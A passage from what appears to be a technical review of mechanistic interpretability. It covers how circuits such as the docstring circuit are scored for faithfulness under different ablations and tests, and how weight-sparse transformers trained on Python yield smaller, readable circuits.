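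Head 1.0 illustrates the main difficulty with scoring a search against a manual circuit, which is that the search is marked wrong for finding a head the researchers overlooked. Heimersheim and Janiak said that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance, so it is probably missing some components, and a search with a perfect score would have missed them too. Syed and colleagues also point out that this scoring can't be used on a task nobody has yet traced, which is where an automatic method would be most useful.

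The manual circuit and the searches also rely on the same prompts and mostly the same kind of corruption, so they are not independent and can miss the same things. Toolkits such as *CircuitKIT* (2026) make it easy to run several search methods on one task and compare the results, but agreement among the methods would not rule out that they all missed something.

As a stricter test, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two tiny transformers whose circuits were known by construction, because a compiler called Tracr had produced their weights from short programs. With corrupted activations, the AUC was 0.679 on one and 0.200, worse than random, on the other. When the search replaced activations with zeros instead, the AUC was 1.000 on both. On docstrings, however, using zeros lowered ACDC's score with KL divergence from 0.982 to 0.906. The best setting therefore depends on the model and the task,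 and on a new task researchers would have no known circuit to help them choose it.

### Different circuits for the same task

Scoring against one reference also assumes there is only one circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenged this assumption on the indirect object task in GPT-2. They ran a search that learns which edges to keep, then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every prompt right when the researchers set all other edges to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both.

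The researchers call this overlap close to chance. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap is about twice that, but still very small. They then found 20 good circuits whose common core kept shrinking as they added more. They also found one with just three edges, none of which was indispensable, because the search could find another good circuit without any given one of them.

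This shows that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. It's less clear that the model normally uses all these circuits. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, even though nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. If the second explanation is right, the search may have assembled a working mechanism from parts that the model doesn't ordinarily use that way. The penalty also forced the circuits to differ, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results of ordinary repeated searches would vary.

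Nobody has reported the same experiment on the docstring model. Its small size might leave less room for alternatives, but some heads seem to matter only after others have been ablated, which suggests some redundancy.

The choice of prompts can also change the result. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit with EAP-IG. One mixture combined addition with recalling which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting circuit recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box task. The circuit found from addition prompts alone scored −17% on the box task, and the one found from box prompts alone scored 12% on addition. The combined circuit was mostly a union of these two, with only 2% of its edges in neither, but one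 could not tell from its good scores that it contained two mechanisms.

They then varied the wording, complexity or subject of prompts within a single task and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Across three models, circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven.

This is relevant to the docstring prompts, although Rai and colleagues did not test them. On the short prompts, where matching and counting give the same answer, a search could merge heads from both mechanisms into one graph. The longer prompts reduce that risk. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before searching, so that each group gets its own circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether a circuit from one group fails on another. Grouping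 ordinary docstrings this way could show whether the model relies on matching for some functions and counting for others. But the line-counting heads would score low unless the corrupted prompts had different numbers of arguments or docstring lines from the originals.

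## Testing whether the circuit accounts for the model

A search can find the same heads as a manual analysis even if both have missed something. To find out how much is missing, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Several such tests of the docstring circuit since 2023 have produced very different results. One reason is that a circuit can match the model's accuracy without giving the same answer to each prompt.

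### Keeping only eight heads

Heimersheim and Janiak ended their study by resample-ablating all the heads outside a chosen set, at every token position. They then counted how often the model still picked the right argument name. With a batch of 50 prompts, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Heads left intact | Accuracy | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 56% | 28 |
| The eight in the circuit | 42% | 21 |
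| The eight plus 1.0 | 48% | 24 |
| The eight plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% | 29 |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% | 36 |

The eight heads do much better than the 17% expected by chance, but the share of the model's performance they recover depends on the baseline. Measured from 17%, they keep 25 of the full model's 39 percentage points, or 64%. Measured from 25%, which a model could get just by ruling out the names already described, they keep 17 of 31 points, or 55%. The logit difference is less favourable, averaging −0.62 for the same eight heads under Conmy and colleagues' corruption, which means that a wrong name scored higher on average.

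With three more heads, the circuit gets one more prompt right than the full model, so eleven heads can reach the model's accuracy under this ablation. This adds little to the explanation, because Heimersheim and Janiak chose the extra heads for their effect on the score and didn't work out what they do. Picking the best additions from 24 remaining heads on so few prompts will also inflate the score somewhat, and they don't report repeating the test on fresh prompts. Head 1.0 has independent support, since all three automatic searches also found it.

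The 72% in the last row makes the match look weaker. Heads 0.0 and 2.2 lower the full model's accuracy, and the eleven-head circuit excludes both. A circuit with all the helpful heads and neither of these two should therefore score about 72%, not 56%. The eleven-head circuit may score only 58% because it also lacks some helpful heads, and their absence roughly cancels the gain from excluding 0.0 and 2.2.

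### How the ablation changes the score

Heimersheim and Janiak tested the circuit by keeping or removing whole heads, although their account of it also specifies connections and token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got significantly different scores.

The test can ablate either nodes or edges. When ablating nodes, if heads 1.4 and 3.0 both stay intact, so does every connection between them, whether or not the circuit's description includes it. Ablating edges is stricter because a head can then send its clean output only to the listed receivers, while the others get a substitute. The manual wiring uses only 37 of the eight heads' 464 edges.

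Researchers must also choose whether to leave head 1.4 intact throughout the prompt or only at the comma and the last `param`, where it has a role in the circuit's description. When Miller and colleagues left heads or edges intact only at the specified positions, the scores changed a great deal and were low. They concluded that the circuit does significant computation at positions outside the description.

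The substitute value also affects the result: with edge ablation, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues suggest that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used edge means.

A different task in the same paper shows why resampling can be harsher than mean ablation. The model had to name a famous player's sport from three options. With the whole model mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, the same as chance. With the whole model resample-ablated, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport, so resampling removed the evidence for the right answer and added evidence for a wrong one. In the docstring task, a resampled head can likewise carry argument names from the corrupted prompt, while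 an average over many prompts doesn't favour any particular name as strongly. A low score under resampling could therefore mean either that the circuit lacks an important head or that the heads outside it are making another name more likely.

Both kinds of ablation leave constant information in place, such as the output of heads 0.2 and 0.4. This also explains ACDC's poor scores on two tiny transformers with known circuits. In one of them, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. The edge has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but can be left out under resampling, which preserves it. The right circuit for a task therefore depends partly on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues searched with resampled activations but scored the results against a reference that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference that assumed resampling,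 ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

The score can also depend on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 2 and −1, and the circuit's are 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.5 for the model and 0.75 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 150% of the model's average. If we divide first, the circuit recovers 50% on one prompt and −50% on the other, which averages to zero. Miller and colleagues found that this order mattered for the indirect object circuit. It would matter even more for docstrings, where the model's logit difference is often negative or close to zero.

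#### The circuit as defined in code

Anyone repeating these tests with auto_circuit, the library released with the paper, should check which circuit it loads. The library's list of docstring heads has eleven entries because it includes 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3. The original study didn't specify where in the prompt these three heads matter, so the library keeps them at every position from the first described argument in the definition to the last `param`.

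The position-specific version of this list has a more serious problem. It keeps head 1.4 at the comma after `size` but not at the last `param`, where the head supplies the name that the docstring described last. Ablating the head there cuts the docstring path, leaving the movers nothing to match against the definition. If the published experiments used the same list of heads, some of the drop in the position-specific node test may come from this gap rather than from a fault in the original account. The gap would not explain low scores in the edge test, because the library's separate list of edges includes the missing connection.

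Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, using edge ablation for a circuit described by its edges and position-specific ablation for one described by positions. By that standard, the 2023 test supports a claim about which heads matter but leaves the connections between them largely untested.

### Statistical tests against ideal and random circuits

A score such as 42% is hard to judge without knowing what a good or a bad circuit would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* supplies two standards of comparison: what an ideal circuit would do, and what random parts of the model do. Its five tests use the logit difference as the score and follow Conmy and colleagues' experimental setup. The docstring circuit had mixed results:

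| Test | Requirement | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts | Fails |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Fails |
| Minimality | Removing any edge matters more than removing a superfluous one | Passes |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than random circuits | Passes against random circuits with 30% of the model's size |
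| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size | Passes against circuits from the rest of the model, but not against circuits from the whole model |

To pass the equivalence test, the circuit has to do better than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The docstring circuit's failure is unsurprising because Conmy and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of −1.6 for the manual wiring. Passing would not have proved much either, because the test doesn't measure the size of each difference. A circuit would pass even if it did much better than the model on half of the prompts and much worse on the other half.

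Failing the independence test means the rest of the model still contains something related to the task. That could be another mechanism for finding the right name, or something less interesting. Some argument names may be easier to predict, which would raise the scores both with and without the circuit. Line-counting heads could also link the scores by favouring the same wrong name in both cases.

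The minimality test compares each edge in a circuit with examples of superfluous edges. Shi and colleagues made these examples by adding a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the new edges and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 times for docstrings. The added edges had effects close to zero, so an edge from the original circuit needed only a small effect to look necessary. Correcting for testing many edges at once made it even harder to declare any edge superfluous. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but Shi and colleagues point out that one can remove a few of its edges without affecting its faithfulness.

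The circuit does best on sufficiency. The manual wiring has about 2.7% of the model's edges, by Conmy and colleagues' count, yet it is more faithful than most random circuits roughly ten times as large. The circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 small did better, beating random circuits 90% as large as the model.

If a circuit contained everything the task needs, a random circuit should match it only when it happens to include that circuit. Shi and colleagues estimated the probability that random circuits of different sizes would match the circuit and the probability that they would include it. The results suggested that a circuit for simple induction in another small model came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit did.

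The result for partial necessity depends on where the random circuits come from. Edges inside the docstring circuit matter more than edges outside it, but random circuits drawn from the whole model can include some of the docstring circuit's own edges. Shi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that if each of those edges is essential, removing a few may do as much damage as removing all of them. In GPT-2 small, they also found that removing a circuit by resampling could do more damage than removing the entire model, so they consider damage alone a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

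### Prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit can do well on average over a set of prompts and still fail badly on some of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures by pairing 1,000 clean docstring prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination, for a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt, resampled everything outside the circuit from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

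They also ran a gentler version with matched pairs. In the examples they print, the two prompts in each pair share the same function name, description words and filler arguments, and differ only in the argument names that the task depends on.

| Pairs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the full model were certain of one token, a divergence of 1.38 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 25%, and a divergence of 3.91 would mean about 2%. The matched mean is fairly close to the 1.1 that Conmy and colleagues found for the manual wiring. The higher mean for mixed pairs is evidence that heads outside the circuit respond to parts of the prompt that the matching rule doesn't use, such as the filler arguments.

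Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt, which defines a function with the arguments `key`, `file`, `filename`, `files`, `line` and `expected`. In one of these pairs, the clean definition contains `fields, model, old`, and the docstring has described `fields` and `model`. The full model correctly predicts `old`, but the circuit predicts `file`. That word appears nowhere in the clean prompt, so some head outside the circuit must be carrying it over from the corrupted prompt.

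In the ten worst matched pairs, the circuit more often repeats a name. In six of them, its top answer is one of the two names the docstring has already described. For example, after `page` and `table`, the full model predicts `files` and the circuit predicts `table` again. The circuit seems not to suppress these names enough. It includes head 1.2, which reduces the movers' attention to docstring names, but other heads may normally help do this.

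These patterns come from very few examples. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for a general explanation of why some docstring prompts fare worse but could not confirm one statistically. Some printed answers also do not fit the reported divergences. In one pair with a divergence of 12.07, both the model and the circuit rank `port` first. The most likely of about 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, and the logarithm of 50,000 is only 10.8, so the circuit's probability for `port` can hardly explain the divergence. The printed answers and the divergences may come from different calculations.

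Another reason the maximum is the least reliable figure is that a larger sample could always contain a worse pair. High percentiles are easier to estimate. By the paper's formula, 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. But the million mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts of each kind, so they contain much less information than a million independent pairs would.

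### Whether the circuit repeats the model's mistakes

The model picks the wrong name on more than a third of the docstring prompts. An explanation of its behaviour should cover these errors too, but most tests reward a circuit for giving the right answer even on prompts the model gets wrong. Some tests exclude those prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu et al.) reports circuits that perfectly replicate the model on docstrings, with a faithfulness of 1, but this was measured after discarding the prompts the model got wrong.

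Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the model's errors separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They used Conmy and colleagues' program to generate 10,000 docstring prompts. The full model picked the right name on 6,464 prompts and a wrong one on the other 3,536.

It chose among 14 candidate names, one right and 13 wrong. An example that Miller and colleagues print for the same benchmark suggests where the wrong names come from. Five are the other names in the clean definition. A corrupted prompt has eight names, six in its definition and two in its docstring, which would account for the rest.

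#### Faithfulness and agreement

The margin is the logit difference on one prompt, here taken over the 14 candidates. Let $\bar m_M$ be the full model's average margin, $\bar m_C$ the circuit's, and $\bar m_\emptyset$ the average when nothing is left of the circuit. Normalised faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\emptyset}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\emptyset}.$$

The score equals 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 if its average margin equals the model's. It can exceed 1, because a circuit can favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

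Agreement compares the choices themselves. If $y$ is the right name, and $\hat y_M$ and $\hat y_C$ are the choices of the model and the circuit, then

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y).$$

The first measure is the share of the model's correct choices that the circuit reproduces, and the second is the share of the model's errors that it reproduces. An error counts as reproduced only if the circuit picks the same wrong name.

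Four invented prompts show how far apart these measures can be:

| Right name | Model's choice and margin | Circuit's choice and margin | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shape` | `shape`, +3 | `shape`, +2 | yes |
| `index` | `index`, +2 | `index`, +1 | yes |
| `port` | `host`, −1 | `port`, +1 | no |
| `label` | `text`, −2 | `value`, −2 | no |

Both average margins are 0.5, so $F$ is exactly 1. The circuit reproduces both correct choices and neither error.

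#### Results on docstrings

Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit of eight heads, two circuits found by ACDC and one found by EAP-IG. In the table below, overall agreement is the average of the two shares, weighted by the number of prompts. The ACDC figures for correct choices are the error agreement plus the reported gap.

| Circuit | Ablation | $F$ | Correct choices reproduced | Errors reproduced | Overall agreement |
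|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 8 heads | mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| Manual, 8 heads | resample | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 44.3% |
| ACDC, 52 edges | mean | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | mean | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | resample | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

For the manual circuit under mean ablation, the overall figure is

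$$0.6464 \times 77.1\% + 0.3536 \times 35.8\% \approx 49.8\% + 12.7\% = 62.5\%.$$

The circuit makes a different choice from the model on more than a third of the prompts, even though its faithfulness is 1.017, close to the ideal value of 1. It still reproduces more of the model's errors than guessing would. Guessing among the 14 candidates would reproduce about 7% of them, and guessing among the five wrong names in the definition would reproduce at most 20%.

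Under resample ablation, the gap between the shares for correct choices and errors shrinks from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because the share for correct choices falls. This is hardly an improvement, since a small gap is meaningful only if both shares are high.

Under mean ablation, ranking the four circuits by faithfulness gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by errors reproduced. The EAP-IG circuit has the lowest faithfulness but matches the model's choices most often. It contains more than a third of the edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph. Size can't fully explain the result, though, because the eight manual heads with all their connections have nearly as many edges.

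The EAP-IG result shows that a circuit can reproduce the model's errors about as well as its correct choices, at least on this task. The method scores edges by their effect on the model's whole output distribution and keeps those with large effects in either direction, so it can keep a head that pushes towards a wrong name. But trying to match the full distribution evidently isn't enough to preserve errors, since the two ACDC circuits came from a search with a similar objective and the smaller one reproduces hardly more errors than the manual circuit.

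Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each removed component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. The manual circuit then had a faithfulness of 0.998, but reproduced only 42.5% of the model's errors and about 82% of its correct choices. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced 60.0% of the errors and about 90% of the correct choices.

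#### Close decisions and missing heads

Errors may be harder to reproduce simply because the model is less certain when it makes them. If two names have nearly the same logit, a small disturbance can change which one the model predicts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model completed correctly and that had the same gap between the top two logits, to within 0.1. They found a match for all but two of the 3,536 errors.

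Under mean ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 72.9% of the matched correct choices and 35.8% of the errors. Matching narrowed the gap only from 41.3 to 37.1 points, so close decisions explain little of it. Under resampling, the gap was already small, and matching reduced it to 4.4 points. After matching, the EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation reproduced errors at a rate 12.6 points higher than correct choices.

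Heads missing from the circuit are a more likely cause. In the 2023 test, removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 raised the full model's accuracy from 56% to 72%, so these heads cause some of its errors. The manual circuit contains neither head, so it should get some prompts right that the model gets wrong. Heads that count docstring lines could cause further errors by favouring the name at the wrong place in the definition. One could test this directly by adding these heads to the circuit and measuring whether it then makes the same mistakes as the model, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment on docstrings.

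In a test on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the published circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors on a fresh set of 26,000 prompts. Restoring 63 selected combinations of head and position raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on correct choices fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41.3%.

Some of the restored heads worked by changing what the existing heads did. For instance, information about the object in the sentence changed how later heads suppressed the repeated name. The larger circuit made 137 new errors, and replacing the object information with that from "snack" corrected 107 of them. An explanation of the task that mentions only the names therefore omits a cause of these errors.

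The model makes errors on only 884 of 100,000 prompts in that task, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. The problem is easier to notice on docstrings because the small model fails on them so often.

Reproducing an error doesn't prove that the circuit contains its cause. On the indirect object task, which has only two candidate names, adding a constant to the wrong name's logit reproduced at least as many errors as some of the attempted repairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat agreement on errors as a necessary but not sufficient test.

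#### Comparing these figures with the 2023 test

The 42% that Heimersheim and Janiak reported is accuracy over all prompts, including those that the full model gets wrong. The manual circuit's 77.1% covers only prompts that the model gets right, so it doesn't show an improvement on their result. The 62.5% isn't directly comparable either, because it counts a shared mistake as a success.

Under mean ablation, the circuit's accuracy on the new prompts must be between about 50% and 73%. The circuit gives the right name on 77.1% of the 6,464 prompts that the model gets right, which is 49.8% of all prompts. It also disagrees with the model on 64.2% of the model's errors, and an unknown share of those disagreements are right answers. The lower figure applies if none are right, and the higher if all are. The same calculation for resample ablation gives a range of about 31% to 52%, which includes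 the 42% from 2023, also obtained by resampling.

A closer comparison isn't possible because other parts of the test also changed. Zhang and colleagues resampled from prompts with new names in both the definition and the docstring, and scored 14 candidates. Heimersheim and Janiak's 42% comes from only 50 prompts. The full model's accuracy was 56% in the 2023 study and 64.6% on the later prompts.

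## Training sparse models on Python to get smaller circuits

The docstring circuit treats each attention head as one unit, although a head such as 1.4 does more than one job. Such heads are hard to analyse partly because nothing in the model's training favoured keeping separate computations apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore changed the training instead of the analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python while forcing nearly all of the weights to zero. The paper came out in November 2025 and was later accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

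In an ordinary, or dense, model, every neuron can read from every element of the residual stream. A common hypothesis is that these models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. A neuron with only a few connections can't help represent many concepts at once, so researchers hope a sparse model will give each concept its own small set of neurons.

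### Keeping only the largest weights

Unlike attn-only-4l, these models have MLP layers. They follow GPT-2's design with some changes, and most have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 elements wide. Their training text consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens of Python closer to ordinary code, all generated by two of OpenAI's base models.

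At each training step, the optimiser first updates all the weights. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, leaving the same fraction of nonzero entries in every matrix. For example, if a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and two are kept, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The optimiser continues to update the zeroed entries, so one can become nonzero again if its absolute value grows larger than that of a kept entry.

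Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of weights allowed to be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most of the points inside each layer.

They leave one component dense, a table that adjusts the logits according to the current token alone, with an entry for each of the 2,048 × 2,048 possible pairs of current and next token. The sparse weights therefore don't have to store which tokens often follow which, and the table's meaning is obvious.

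Sparsity makes a much finer circuit diagram practical. Each node is a single MLP neuron, one channel (element) of a head's query, key or value, or one residual stream channel that a layer reads from or writes to. Each edge is one nonzero weight, whereas an edge between two heads in the docstring graph stands for thousands of weights.

### Pruning with learned masks

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a Python snippet. Some depend on one earlier token, such as whether a string opened with a single or double quote, or whether a loop began with `for` or `while`. Others need more context. In one, the model must copy the right name after the equals sign in a line like `self.x = x`. In another, it must tell whether a function's last argument will have a default value, given that the earlier ones do.

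For each task, a program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do the job. It gives every node $i$ a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. A node that goes is frozen at its mean activation $\bar{x}_i$ over the pretraining data, so the rest of the model receives

$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i.$$

The mask is the same at every token position and on every prompt. The program adjusts the masks by gradient descent to minimise

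$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the price of each node. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

After this training, the program adjusts $k$ until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right completion a probability of about $e^{-0.15} = 86\%$, while an even guess between the two options would give a loss of 0.69. Before the final measurement, the program rescales and shifts the pruned model's logits to fit the task. Gao and colleagues are not sure this step is justified in general.

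This search selects nodes based on the score they produce together, whereas ACDC removes an edge only if doing so barely changes the output. This difference mattered in later criticism.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Freezing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance, so by this measure the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

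The main measure of size is the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. If 20 nodes in one layer feed 20 in the next, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a sparse model might have ten. Some of the reduction could therefore come from sparser wiring among a similar number of nodes. Having fewer edges still makes the wiring easier to read, but a 16-fold reduction in edges doesn't mean that the behaviour involves 16 times fewer nodes.

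Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

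### Closing a string

The clearest circuit decides whether to close a string with `')` or `")`. The tokenizer always treats the opening `('` and `("` as single tokens, so the model only has to find that token and copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active on either opening token. A second neuron is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
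2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to whatever position has a large key, which is the opening quote.
3. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

If the opening quote gets 90% of the attention and its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.9 or −0.9. The argument movers in the docstring circuit work similarly, but their query has to change with the last argument described, while this head's query can stay the same because only one kind of token matters.

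The two neurons, the key and query channel, and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone might be able to find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

They also looked at the head's output across the pretraining data. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they chose this node as an especially clean example. This pattern is good evidence that the pruned circuit describes something in the full model, but it also suggests that the circuit is incomplete. After a string closes, its opening quote is still in the context, so the mechanism above would keep copying the quote type. Something else, perhaps among the other 32 edges, must bring the output back to zero. The task didn't test this because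 its prompts always end inside a string.

### Measuring bracket depth by averaging

In a second task, the model predicts whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. In a simplified form, the circuit has seven nodes and four edges and works in three stages.

The embedding of `[` writes to a few residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 combines them into a signal that marks an opening bracket.

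**Average.** The attention head with that value channel has a query close to zero and nearly constant keys, so it spreads its attention almost evenly. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens so far are opening brackets and the signal is 1 for each, the head writes

$$d = \frac{b}{n}.$$

**Threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses $d$ in its query. It also has a learned attention sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention when no token has a high score. When $d$ is small, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When $d$ is large, the tokens outscore the sink and the head raises the logit of `]]`.

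Gao and colleagues call $d$ the nesting depth, but it is really the density of opening brackets. Density and depth agree on ordinary prompts of similar length, and come apart when the length changes or there are brackets outside the list. To see how, suppose that the attention escaping the sink is

$$w = \frac{e^{100d}}{e^{100d} + e^{9}},$$

so that the head switches on at about $d = 0.09$. With these invented values, the circuit behaves as follows:

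| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | $d$ | $w$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.06 | `]`, right |
| Nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.97 | `]]`, right |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 32 | 0.063 | 0.06 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray `[` in a comment | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.73 | `]]`, wrong |

The longer nested list has exactly the same density as the short flat one, so no threshold on $d$ could separate them.

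Both failures occur in the full, unpruned model. An unmatched `[` in a code comment made it close a flat list with `]]`. Lengthening a nested list made it predict `]`, and the errors tracked the fall in the channel that carries $d$. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss after pruning, because the circuit predicted mistakes on prompts that were not used to find it.

The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability. They may use the same kind of average, but they could also lose track of brackets for some other reason, and Gao and colleagues did not trace their circuits.

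The small diagram also omits a signal from layer 3, which is similar to the one layer 2 writes to the same channel. The researchers removed it by hand and scaled up layer 2's output to compensate. To check that layer 3 was redundant there, they replaced its output on that channel with a linear function of layer 2's. Loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. So layer 3's output on that channel mostly, but not entirely, repeats layer 2's. The six channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without the task prompts.

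They also partly traced a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### What the method costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. The main reason is that graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second at half precision, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Better software would reduce the difference, but the researchers don't expect unstructured sparsity ever to be as efficient as dense models. They therefore rule out training a frontier model this way, but hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3.

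Each of the three circuits also took a researcher roughly a day of work, even though the team had picked the tasks because they looked simple.

Even in sparse models, not every node has one meaning. In the more complex tasks, a concept often spreads over several nodes that also do other things, though less than in dense models. How strongly a node activates can also matter. One node in the bracket task has three activation levels, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so the label "active inside lists" would not fully describe it.

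### Bridges to dense models

Since dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a fixed dense model and added bridges, which translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. In each bridge, an encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder maps them back.

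The training objective rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models' activations. It also rewards matching the dense model's final prediction when one model runs up to a chosen depth and the other finishes from the translated activations. Training covers only mixtures that switch models once, out of the $2^L$ possible when each of $L$ layers can be sparse or dense.

A bridge can then turn a change to one sparse channel into a change to the whole dense residual stream. If the channel has activation $a$ on the real prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt, and $g$ is the channel's direction in the dense model according to the bridge, the researchers add

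$$\alpha\,(a' - a)\,g$$

to the dense activations, with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

They tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. For quotes, changing the channel that records the quote type from double to single steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. In the other task, a line should end in a colon after `while True` but not after `return True`. Changing the relevant channel on a `return True` prompt made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotes.

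These results show that the bridge can find directions in a dense model that control a chosen feature, but not that the dense model computes the feature through the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

### Whether the model uses the pruned circuit

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) challenges the pruning method. Earlier work had used masks alone to make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. A search through enough nodes might likewise assemble a working circuit that the trained model never uses.

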